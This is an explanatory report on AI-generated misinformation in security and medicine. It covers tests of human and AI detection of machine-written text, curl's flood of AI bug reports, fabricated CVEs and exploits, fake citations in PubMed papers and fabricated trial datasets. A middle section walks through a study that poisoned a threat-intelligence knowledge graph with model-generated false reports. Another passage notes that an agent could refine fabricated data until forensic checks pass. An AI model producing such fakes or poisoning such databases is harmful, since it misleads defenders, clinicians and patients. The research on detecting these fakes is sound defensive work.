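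Readers trying to recognise AI-written text rely on other features of the prose. The urologists suspected AI when an abstract seemed generic or lacked concrete clinical detail. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025), readers of German medical essays suspected AI when a text repeated itself or lacked coherence. These cues reflect how a particular model writes. A forger can edit them out, and readers may wrongly suspect an honest researcher who writes repetitively.

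Hack and colleagues cite an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, in which reviewers correctly identified the author as human or AI exactly half the time. They marked essays down heavily when they suspected AI. If journals reviewed papers this way, authors could lose credit for sound work because of a guess no better than chance.

### Knowing the subject or knowing AI

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and AI models wrote the other half using the same titles. On the first 60 articles, four readers who did not use AI for writing recognised 56.7 percent of the AI articles and mistook 51.7 percent of the human ones for AI, though they were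 confident in their answers. Five readers who often used AI for writing or editing recognised 92.7 percent of the AI articles and misjudged about 4 percent of the human ones.

The study began with five readers, and the only one who edited AI text every day was almost perfect. It then added four more people with similar habits, and all four did well without any training or feedback. These five good readers were therefore not simply the top scorers from a large group. The majority vote of the first reader and the four recruits was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

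The formula used to calculate the German physicians' d′ also allows a rough comparison. In the authorship rows, the target is an AI-written text, and a false alarm is a human-written text that readers took for AI. For the physicians, the target is a true abstract, and a false alarm is a false abstract they would have acted on.

| Readers | Skill tested | Targets picked out | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
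| Urologists, Claude's abstracts only | Authorship | 40.0% | 37.6% | 0.06 |
| Urologists, all AI abstracts | Authorship | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.30 |
| Readers who did not write with AI | Authorship | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 |
| Frequent users of AI for writing | Authorship | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.20 |
| German physicians | Truth | 77.5% | 57.5% | 0.57 |

The frequent users recognised words and habits that the models overused, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, whereas the inexperienced readers believed the opposite. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, which explains many of their false accusations.

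It is unclear how well this skill would transfer to professional documents. Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers, and a structured abstract leaves less room for personal style than a magazine article. The skill may also be less effective on newer models. One of the five expert readers recognised at least 87 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro. When the researchers told o1-Pro to write in a more human way, this reader recognised none. The other four still did well, so a journal would be safer relying on several expert readers than on one.

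Expertise in a field seems to help readers little in recognizing AI-written text about it. Doru and colleagues gave 22 medical specialists and 13 humanities scholars pairs of essays on medical topics, one by a student and one by ChatGPT 3.5. The specialists identified ChatGPT's essay 72 percent of the time and the scholars 65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers did no better on topics they knew well. Only three of the 187 reasons they gave for their choices concerned errors of content.

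Experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference in that study either, which seems to conflict with the results from the freelancers. But the German readers took part in mid-2023, when few people had used a chatbot much. Only seven of the 35 reported real experience with ChatGPT, and trying it gives less practice than editing its prose every day. The better explanation is that readers in any profession need long practice with AI writing to recognise it.

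Judging whether a text is true should depend much more on knowledge of the field. The psychiatrist who reviewed ChatGPT's fake neurosurgery article, for example, spotted an implausible rate of improvement, which knowing the adjectives ChatGPT uses most would not have revealed. But the psychiatrist knew the article was fake, and the German physicians, who also had relevant training, did poorly without such a warning.

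Some evidence also suggests that learning about AI does not protect doctors from false content. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial measured the doctors' own diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often they noticed an error.

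Even an expert who has completely mastered a field cannot always detect a fabricated abstract by reading it. If a forger invents a trial and chooses plausible results, the abstract may be word for word what an honest researcher would have written, in which case nothing in the text would reveal the fabrication.

### What reading tests leave out

The main objection to these experiments is that professionals don't have to rely on reading alone. A doctor who doubts an abstract can search for the paper, look up the trial's registration or ask a colleague. Many experiments rule this out. Hack and colleagues had to remove every title, author and journal name to keep the test fair, but a doctor would use those details in a search. Doru and colleagues asked their readers to decide without extensive research. ChatGPT had supplied the references for its own essays, so checking them in PubMed for a few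 minutes might have revealed which essays it wrote.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that AI models supplied on the intensive care of neurological patients. More than a quarter matched no real publication, and readers could not have told many of these fabricated references from genuine ones without searching several databases.

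The objection is therefore right about what a reading test can measure. A d′ of 0.57 measures how well 20 physicians judged short texts, so it doesn't show how well medicine as a whole can distinguish true studies from false ones.

But the task is easier in these experiments than at work. Participants in an authorship test know that some of the texts come from a machine, and they usually have time to think about each one. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, people chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who had been warned that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those without a warning. A doctor reading journal abstracts between patients normally gets no warning and has no particular reason to look up any one of them.

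Professional rules can depend on more checking than professionals actually do. A 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), a physician, cites this policy and asks whether physicians can still verify AI output. The reading experiments suggest that they often can't by judgment alone. Whether they can by searching depends on whether they have time and what the search can establish.

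Searching for a cited paper is most useful when the forger has invented the reference. It is much less useful when a journal has published a paper about a trial that never took place. A doctor who searches for that paper will find it in PubMed with a working identifier and a list of authors, and may trust it more for having checked.

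## What can false security reports do to the people and systems that rely on them?

Like a fraudulent trial in PubMed, a false security report can end up in an official database, where analysts can find it. Software may also store the report's claims or raise an alert before anyone has read it.

### How a report reaches analysts and their tools

Threat intelligence usually starts with a report from someone who has seen part of an attack or found a weakness. A malware analyst may describe a malicious program on a blog, or a company may publish how intruders entered its network. Some reports are written in ordinary prose, while others use a structured format such as STIX, which programs can read. Analysts use these reports to learn what to look for. Automated tools also crawl them, extract the details and pass them to systems that detect intrusions.

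Software flaws go through a more formal process. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the process at curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations. The finder reports the flaw privately, and several of curl's maintainers test the claim. If they confirm it, they agree on its severity with the finder, write a fix and publish the flaw with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known weakness.

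A finder can also request a CVE number from the MITRE Corporation through a public form. The US National Vulnerability Database may add a severity score out of ten, other databases copy the entry, and companies' scanners compare it with the software they have installed. Some companies automatically create a repair task for every flaw with a high enough score. According to *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an entry can pass through all these steps without anyone reproducing the flaw.

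### The 2021 experiment

Ranade and colleagues tested whether a language model could write threat intelligence that would mislead both analysts and automated tools. They used a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on 1,000 articles from Krebs on Security, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups.

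The researchers made each fake by giving the model the first sentence of a genuine text and letting it write the rest. When the sentence was about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, the model placed the group in Moscow, although parts of what followed were true. When the sentence came from a record about a WordPress quiz plugin, the model named the right plugin but gave the wrong version and type of attack.

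Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 fake texts as true or fake. None of them saw both a genuine text and the fake that began with the same sentence. They were not allowed to use search engines or other outside sources.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |

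The professionals accepted 78.6 percent of the fakes and 73.6 percent of the genuine texts. Their d′, the measure of discrimination used for the German physicians, was about −0.16, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

Ranade and colleagues give two figures for overall accuracy, 36.8 percent and 47.5 percent. Only the second matches their table, in which the professionals correctly judged 206 genuine texts and 60 fakes, or 266 of 560 texts. The first is 206 divided by 560, so it seems to leave out the fakes that the professionals caught.

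The 74 genuine texts that they rejected are also a concern, because an analyst who dismisses a genuine warning may leave a flaw unfixed. An attacker could therefore benefit from sending large numbers of fake reports even if their only effect was to make analysts distrust every report.

The fakes that the professionals caught tended to contain more language errors, which suggests that the professionals relied partly on writing quality. Newer models make far fewer of these errors. However, a quick search would have shown that APT41 is Chinese. The researchers counted every machine-written text as fake, although some were partly true, so the experiment did not cleanly separate recognising false claims from recognising AI writing.

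### How a false sentence becomes a stored fact

Ranade and colleagues also tried data poisoning, which means planting false material where an automated system will learn from it or store it as fact. They targeted a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Analysts can search such a graph for what others have reported about past attacks.

The example concerned the SolarWinds hack, a months-long breach at a company that makes network monitoring software. Security experts took over a web domain the attackers were using and turned it into a "killswitch" to stop the operation. In the model's version, the killswitch was a service, and a malicious user clicked an icon to connect its page to a target.

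The group's software processed this sentence with two programs. The first picked out terms and labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack methods. The second looked for relationships between the terms and linked both methods to the SolarWinds campaign as methods it had used. The software added these two false links to the graph, alongside links from genuine reports.

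When the researchers queried the graph for campaigns in which the attackers had clicked an icon, it returned the SolarWinds hack. A query for the methods used in that hack returned four results, two from genuine reports and two from the false sentence. An analyst could not have told from the list which results were false.

This demonstration shows that false text can enter a knowledge graph and come back as an answer, but the researchers did not measure harm to a working defence. They kept the fakes on their own machines and fed them into their own software, so they did not learn whether the false sentence would have passed another organisation's checks or changed what an intrusion detection system blocked. The phrase "clicks an icon" is also too vague to help an attacker much.

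A more dangerous version would insert particular internet addresses or program names so that defensive systems treated them as harmless. Ranade and colleagues left this for future work, but they cite an earlier demonstration by researchers at the security company McAfee that used files instead of text. In it, an attacker uploaded altered copies of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, and intrusion detection systems that used its data classified the altered copies as ransomware too.

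### A later test of authorship

In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) ran a similar test with TinyLlama, a small downloadable model that they fine-tuned on a desktop computer. They gave it roughly the first dozen words of a genuine passage and asked it to continue with two or three realistic sentences. They then picked 50 of the most convincing results and mixed them with 50 passages written by people.

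Ten analysts and eleven cybersecurity students tried to tell generated passages from human-written ones. Their average accuracy was 49.95 percent, and the best participant scored 61 percent. On average, they mistook 57 percent of the generated passages for human work and 43 percent of the human-written passages for generated text. The analysts did slightly better than the students, but their scores were also close to chance.

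When four general-purpose language models judged the same passages, GPT-4o was right 52 percent of the time, Llama 4 66 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 85 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent. The passages evidently contained patterns that the human readers missed.

Pietrzak and colleagues also trained their own detector. Its accuracy was 98.5 percent on text similar to its training material, but fell to 88.5 percent on new text from a version of TinyLlama without the extra security training. Its accuracy was 84 percent on the 100 passages from the human test, where it caught all 50 generated passages but wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 human ones. That many false alarms would be a serious nuisance in a feed made up mostly of genuine reports.

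Even these lower figures may overstate the detector's performance. An earlier version had labelled all 100 test passages as AI-generated, so the team added a second model for short texts. They then set the length at which the detector switched models partly by checking its results on these same passages.

As in the urology test, the participants and the detector assessed authorship, not truth. This distinction has become very important to software maintainers, who now receive many accurate reports written with AI.

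### False bug reports at curl

In 2019, curl began a bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, but Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, was considering ending the payments. About 20 percent of that year's submissions were AI "slop", and only about 5 percent had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025).

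*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes a report that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened. The report also included an invented session with a debugger, a tool that programmers use to examine software as it runs, with made-up readings from the processor. Maintainers would normally take details like these as evidence that someone had reproduced the problem.

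Each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team, usually for about 30 minutes each but sometimes for up to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and the team had just received eight in one week. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg writes that many of the reporters seemed to believe they were helping, so many of the false reports were probably misinformation rather than disinformation. The prospect of a reward also encouraged people to submit whatever a chatbot produced. LWN reports that a disclosure form, bans and public shaming did not solve the problem, and the curl project closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

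The reports then got much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were genuine vulnerabilities. That rate was at least as high as in 2024, before the slop arrived. Reports were also coming in about twice as fast as in 2025. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wrote that by October curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate but much too long.

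Closing the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Contributors to more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js also supported this account. The responses were informal and not part of a survey, but they suggest that better AI tools were a major cause.

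A recent batch of reports shows what the tools still get wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
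| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and the main error was exaggerating its importance. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11 percent confirmation rate is not directly comparable with April's rate.

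### Fabricated flaws in official databases

False reports were still appearing in July 2026, when someone published 55 advisories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The advisories claimed to describe flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and other software, and many received CVE numbers. Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, reports that 54 were fabricated and that the other described a real bug but included unverified details.

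JFrog examined six of the SQLite advisories. One placed the flaw in a function that first appeared in SQLite two years after the supposedly affected version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. A third listed a new version as fixed, although the relevant file had not changed. JFrog also ran the sample attacks from the advisories on SQLite, and none caused a crash.

The US database had nonetheless given two of the six a score of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, a major supplier of Linux software, gave one a 10 and reduced it to 7.6 a day later.

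MITRE and most other bodies that issue CVE numbers for other people's software work on an honour system, and they often lack the money or equipment to test claims themselves, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). SQLite's creator reports in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE also did not contact SQLite's developers about the fake entries. Analysts began writing to Hipp about them on 29 July, and MITRE withdrew the entries on 31 July after several organisations complained.

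The AI-writing detector that JFrog used also flagged the advisories, but this was weaker evidence than the missing functions. Berger does not establish who submitted the advisories or why, so they may have been a deliberate attack, a bid for attention or a careless experiment.

Constantin (2026) argues in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that AI agents that repair software are especially likely to fall for false entries. Berger describes how an agent might search for the missing function, write a patch for it and make needless changes to working code. This danger is plausible, but neither Constantin nor Berger describes an actual case. Hipp offers some contrary evidence. The Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. An agent that checks the source code before acting may therefore catch a false entry that the databases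 missed.

### Exploits that do not work

After a major flaw becomes public, researchers often publish a proof of concept, a short program that shows how to exploit it. Defenders run these programs to check whether their systems are vulnerable and to develop rules that detect attacks. The programs attract attention, so people have a reason to publish one quickly even if it does not work.

In December 2025, public exploits appeared for React2Shell, a flaw in the React web software that let attackers run their own code on a server. Datadog Security Labs reported that the first one came out within hours and did not work, and that AI had visibly written some of the others. A working exploit followed on 4 December. Trend Micro eventually counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality and warned that misconceptions about the flaw could lead organisations to adopt ineffective defences.

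A broken exploit can mislead defenders. A team that tries it on a vulnerable server and sees nothing happen may wrongly conclude that the server is safe, and a detection rule written to match it may miss real attacks. Attackers also waste time on broken exploits. Amazon's cloud business saw many of them trying React2Shell exploits that could not work in practice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

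The problem grew in 2026. VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploits and sells the resulting data, had in recent years accepted about 51 percent of the exploits it found on GitHub. By August, its acceptance rate for 2026 was about 45 percent, as Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*. Convincing fakes were a minority of the rejected entries. The most common reason for rejection was that an entry contained no exploit code, often just an AI-written summary, and the second was that it contained AI-written code that did not work.

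The fakes received few "stars" from GitHub users, so Peterson thinks they fooled few people. Peterson is more worried about commercial security products that count every exploit on GitHub as a sign of danger without testing it. VulnCheck has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an alternative to unfiltered data, but the concern is reasonable. A product that treats a flaw as urgent because exploit code exists could rank a flaw with a fake exploit above a more dangerous one.

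Fake exploits became more common while bug reports improved. A likely reason is that anyone can post code on GitHub without testing it, while maintainers check a bug report before accepting it. A lack of AI ability does not explain the difference. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports that a downloadable model, given only the official advisory and the fix, triggered at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 known flaws in browsers and operating systems. The median cost was about $25.

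### What each costs the defender

The costs fall on different people, and researchers have measured few of them.

| False material | Who has to deal with it | Known cost | Possible further harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat report | Analysts and automated tools | Not measured outside experiments | Wrong alerts, or distrust of genuine warnings |
| Bug report | The software's maintainers | About 1.5 to 12 hours of work each at curl in 2025 | Delays in repairing real flaws |
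| Database entry | Potentially everyone who uses the software | No total available | Needless changes to working systems |
| Exploit code | Teams that test systems and write detection rules | No total available | False reassurance, or rules that miss real attacks |

A false bug report probably does the least harm overall, because one team can reject it for everyone. A false database entry may send thousands of organisations looking for the same nonexistent flaw. Changing a working system in response can also be risky. On 5 December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare made a change to protect against React2Shell that caused significant failures on its network. React2Shell was a real flaw, so the risk was arguably worth taking, but taking a similar risk for an invented flaw would have brought no benefit.

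Checking reports costs far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. Someone who wanted to exhaust a security team would only need each finding to look convincing enough for a reviewer to open it.

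Accurate reports can take even more work to handle than false ones. The curl team can close a false report once it has shown that the function it describes does not exist, but a real bug also needs a repair, which makes the software safer. Stenberg says in his slides that each current report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. In his weekly update of 24 October 2026, he wrote that curl was receiving about ten new reports a day. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, months after false reports had practically stopped.

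## How does fabricated research enter the medical literature?

The maintainers of curl can test a bug report by running the program, but medical editors have no comparable test for a clinical trial, because the patients and their records are in hospitals the editors never visit. Before a study influences a doctor's decision, several groups of people check whether it was well designed and clearly reported, but nearly all of them assume that it took place.

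### From manuscript to guideline

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example submits its invented blood-pressure trial to a journal. The journal's staff typically check for plagiarism, a statement of ethics approval and an entry in a public trial register. A forger can pass all of these checks. The register, for instance, contains the researchers' own description of their plans, and its staff don't visit hospitals to see whether any patients enrolled.

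Some publishers also use software at this stage. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes ImageTwin and Proofig, which look for copied or altered figures, and Statcheck, which recalculates a paper's p-values from its other statistics. Statcheck could catch a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes, but not invented results that are consistent with one another.

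The manufacturer could also post the manuscript as a preprint. Preprint servers usually do some basic screening, but they don't review the methods or ask for the data. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers released false studies of bixonimania, an eye disease they had made up to test chatbots.

Journal peer reviewers never see the patients. They also do not have the raw data, instrument logs or original image files, as BiteSize Bio, a website for laboratory biologists, points out. Journals ask authors for the underlying database only when they notice obvious anomalies, according to Priante and Gabanelli (2026), in *L’IA non solo inventa dati scientifici, ma può anche essere addestrata*, an investigation for the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*.

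Editors can detect far more false data when they ask for each patient's results. John Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined trials submitted there between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 44 percent of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet of individual patient data contained false data, compared with 2 percent of the 373 trials without one. The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that many false datasets go unnoticed when nobody asks to see them.

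Reviewers and editors sometimes miss much more obvious signs. In March 2024, *Radiology Case Reports* published an article about treating damaged blood vessels in the liver. As Priante and Gabanelli describe, the authors had left in a chatbot's apology, which said that it was an AI language model and had no access to information about specific patients. The journal withdrew the article in May. The apology shows that nobody had read the text carefully before publication, though it doesn't prove that the authors invented the patient.

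Once the journal publishes the trial, PubMed lists it. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, assesses journals but does not re-examine each paper, so an entry there confirms only that the paper exists.

Researchers conducting a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question using a planned search, may then find the fabricated trial. They usually judge each trial's risk of bias, for example by checking how its investigators assigned patients to treatments. A forger can describe a perfect method, so a fabricated trial may score better than a real one.

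Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' results into one estimate. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in its estimate. Suppose three genuine trials of the blood-pressure drug found no effect on strokes, while the invented trial reports a third fewer strokes. All four have a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for risk ratios. The combined estimate is a 10 percent reduction in strokes, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 26 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase, so a careful reader would not conclude that the drug works.

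If the forger claims four times as many patients, the invented trial's standard error falls to about 0.1, and it counts for more than the three real trials together. The combined estimate becomes a 21 percent reduction, with an interval from 8 to 32 percent, so the drug now appears to work. The forger only has to type a larger number, while recruiting more real patients takes years and a great deal of money.

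Panels that write clinical guidelines weigh such reviews alongside a treatment's harms and costs. They rate how certain the evidence is, but they mostly rely on the reviews' account of what that evidence is.

A fabricated reference is less likely than a fabricated study to end up in a meta-analysis, because the team has to obtain each trial report to extract its numbers, and a fabricated reference has no report behind it. Fabricated references are more likely to survive in a paper's introduction or discussion, where an author can cite a source without opening it.

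### The *Lancet* audit of references

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited references in published papers. Topaz had also led the test of 26 language models described earlier. Topaz's own experience prompted the audit. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, an AI app Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a false reference, which got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

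The team took papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports a total of 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that links to a specific paper's record, and excluded the other 23 percent.

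The review covered in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) used software to retrieve the record for each reference's identifier and compare it with the details in the reference. When the two did not match, the software applied further filters to remove false alarms, such as abbreviated titles. It then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as an error if the paper existed under a different identifier, and as fabricated if none of the databases contained it.

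The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is about one in every 24,000 references and one in every 880 papers it checked, but the rate rose steeply over the period.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4.0 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

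The twelvefold rise cited in many news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which reached 51.3 at the end of 2025. By early 2026, that number was about 14 times its 2023 level. The share of papers with fabricated references had risen less, about tenfold, because the average affected paper contained about 1.6 of them, up from 1.1.

Of the affected papers, 2,564 contained one or two fabricated references and 246 contained three or more. In a 2025 paper on surgery to divert urine after bladder removal, 18 of the 30 references checked were false. The false references fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

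The team estimated that about 91 percent of the references its system classed as fabricated really were fabricated. If this rate holds for the whole audit, about 3,680 of the 4,046 references were fabricated and about 360 were wrongly classed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, says that the team tested its approach on 500 records but gave too few details of how the AI system worked and how the team corrected its errors.

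Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate what share of all fabricated references its system caught. The system may have missed many. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argues that few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so software at the publisher or the archive probably adds most of them. An invented reference would then get an identifier only if the software mistook it for a real paper, and the most blatant inventions would be among the 23 percent of references that the team left out. This argument is plausible, and the commenter found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

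Other estimates are much higher. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references.

Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers, 57 percent higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These figures appear to count papers with false references, not the references themselves, because they fit the overall average of 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, and so more chances to include a false reference, which means their rate per reference may be no higher. The finding is still worrying because doctors often read a review instead of the original studies.

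The audit does not establish what caused the false references or whether anyone intended to deceive. Topaz and colleagues list three possible causes: misconduct, careless use of AI, and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers). The timing suggests AI played a large part. The team argues that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear, so AI-assisted papers would have reached the archive from mid-2024. But 200 days after ChatGPT's launch was June 2023, so publication delays explain only part of the gap between the launch and mid-2024. Researchers may have adopted the tools gradually, and the team says more paper mill activity and changes in the archive's journal coverage may also have contributed.

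A paper with a false reference may still report real work. A surgeon might operate on 50 patients, record the results honestly, and let a chatbot supply a reference for the introduction. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate incidental references from those that support a paper's conclusions. Hosseini and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health had drawn this distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. In a review article, for example, the cited studies can serve as the data, so inventing a study resembles inventing a result.

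Editors disagree about what should happen to affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, while Topaz and Resnik would retract only when the reference matters to the findings. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that 98.4 percent of the affected papers, all but about 45, had received no correction, retraction or other publisher action by the time of the audit. Many of the papers were only months old, so their publishers may not have known about the problem. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that most people assume someone is checking.

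### Invented patients

Some doctors faked trial patients long before language models existed. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which ran from 1989 to 1995, tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 people who had already had a stroke or mini-stroke. According to *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?* (Igiogbe, 2026), a centre in the Dutch town of Almelo reported 438 patients, at least 349 of whom had never taken part. The neurologist in charge had created false records using the identities of real patients from the clinic.

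The centre's data looked wrong in several ways. No minor side effects were reported, although dipyridamole commonly causes headaches. Blood pressure readings varied too little, and some visits fell on weekends, when the study did not allow them. The investigators became suspicious in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later, when protein analysis showed that the centre's blood samples were mixed from the blood of just a few people. They left the centre's data out of the published results.

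In 2021, researchers ran 838 statistical tests on the data from each of the trial's 60 centres. Almelo was the second most unusual, and the method would have flagged it as early as May 1991. The most unusual centre had a legitimate explanation: its patients were exceptionally old and had complicated illnesses. Investigators can therefore use such tests to decide which hospital to visit, but not to prove fraud.

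Language models make it much quicker to invent patient records. In 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that GPT-4 could produce a dataset supporting a conclusion chosen in advance. Hanson, reporting on their paper for Medical Device Network, wrote that this took minutes. Matthias Wjst, a German researcher, objected in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* that making a credible dataset was much more complicated than news coverage had suggested.

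*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco et al., 2025) describes a later, more demanding test by a team that included Wjst and Giannaccare. The team asked GPT-4o to create 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies, each comparing two treatments. They found signs of fabrication in 103 of the 304 forensic tests they ran on the datasets, or 33.9 percent. Some patients had names that did not match their sex, ages that did not match their dates of birth, or first visits on a weekend. The last digits of some measurements followed repetitive patterns, and variables that should have been related hardly correlated.

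The researchers used these results to write detailed instructions for a custom version of ChatGPT, which produced 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on these datasets, or 4.6 percent, found signs of fabrication. Four of the datasets passed every test, and the other eight had suspicious distributions or other faults.

Even the eight datasets with remaining faults might escape an editor's attention. Genuine data also fail about one in 20 statistical tests by chance at the usual threshold. Not all the forensic checks were tests of this kind, but a failure rate of 4.6 percent would not clearly distinguish a fabricated dataset from a genuine one. To know how useful the checks are, researchers would need to run them on many genuine datasets as well.

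Igiogbe points out that the datasets were deliberately simple and that people had helped the model decide how to distribute the variables. A large trial may record dozens of measurements on hundreds of patients at many hospitals, and the relationships between those measurements are harder to imitate. But the researchers created their datasets in November 2024, and an AI agent could now, as Igiogbe suggests, run the standard tests on its own output and correct whatever fails, without anyone writing the instructions by hand.

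The Italian press returned to the subject in September 2026 with *ChatGpt, il pericolo nascosto nella ricerca medica* (Coatti, 2026), which describes invented patients with names, dates of birth, medical visits, treatments and outcomes. Priante and Gabanelli warned that a researcher, perhaps sponsored by a drug company, could invent an entire study showing that an ineffective medicine works and pass it off as real. These experiments support the warning, but they do not show how often such fraud occurs, because the researchers made their datasets to test detection methods.

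Blood samples and interviews with the supposed participants exposed the Almelo fraud. A language model can fill in a spreadsheet, but an inspector who visits the hospital can also ask for blood samples and for patients who remember taking the drug, which the model can't supply.

### Altered images

Laboratory papers often use images as evidence. A western blot, for example, shows proteins in a sample as dark bands, and a thicker or darker band generally means more of that protein. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change such images enough to reverse a study's conclusion without experts noticing.

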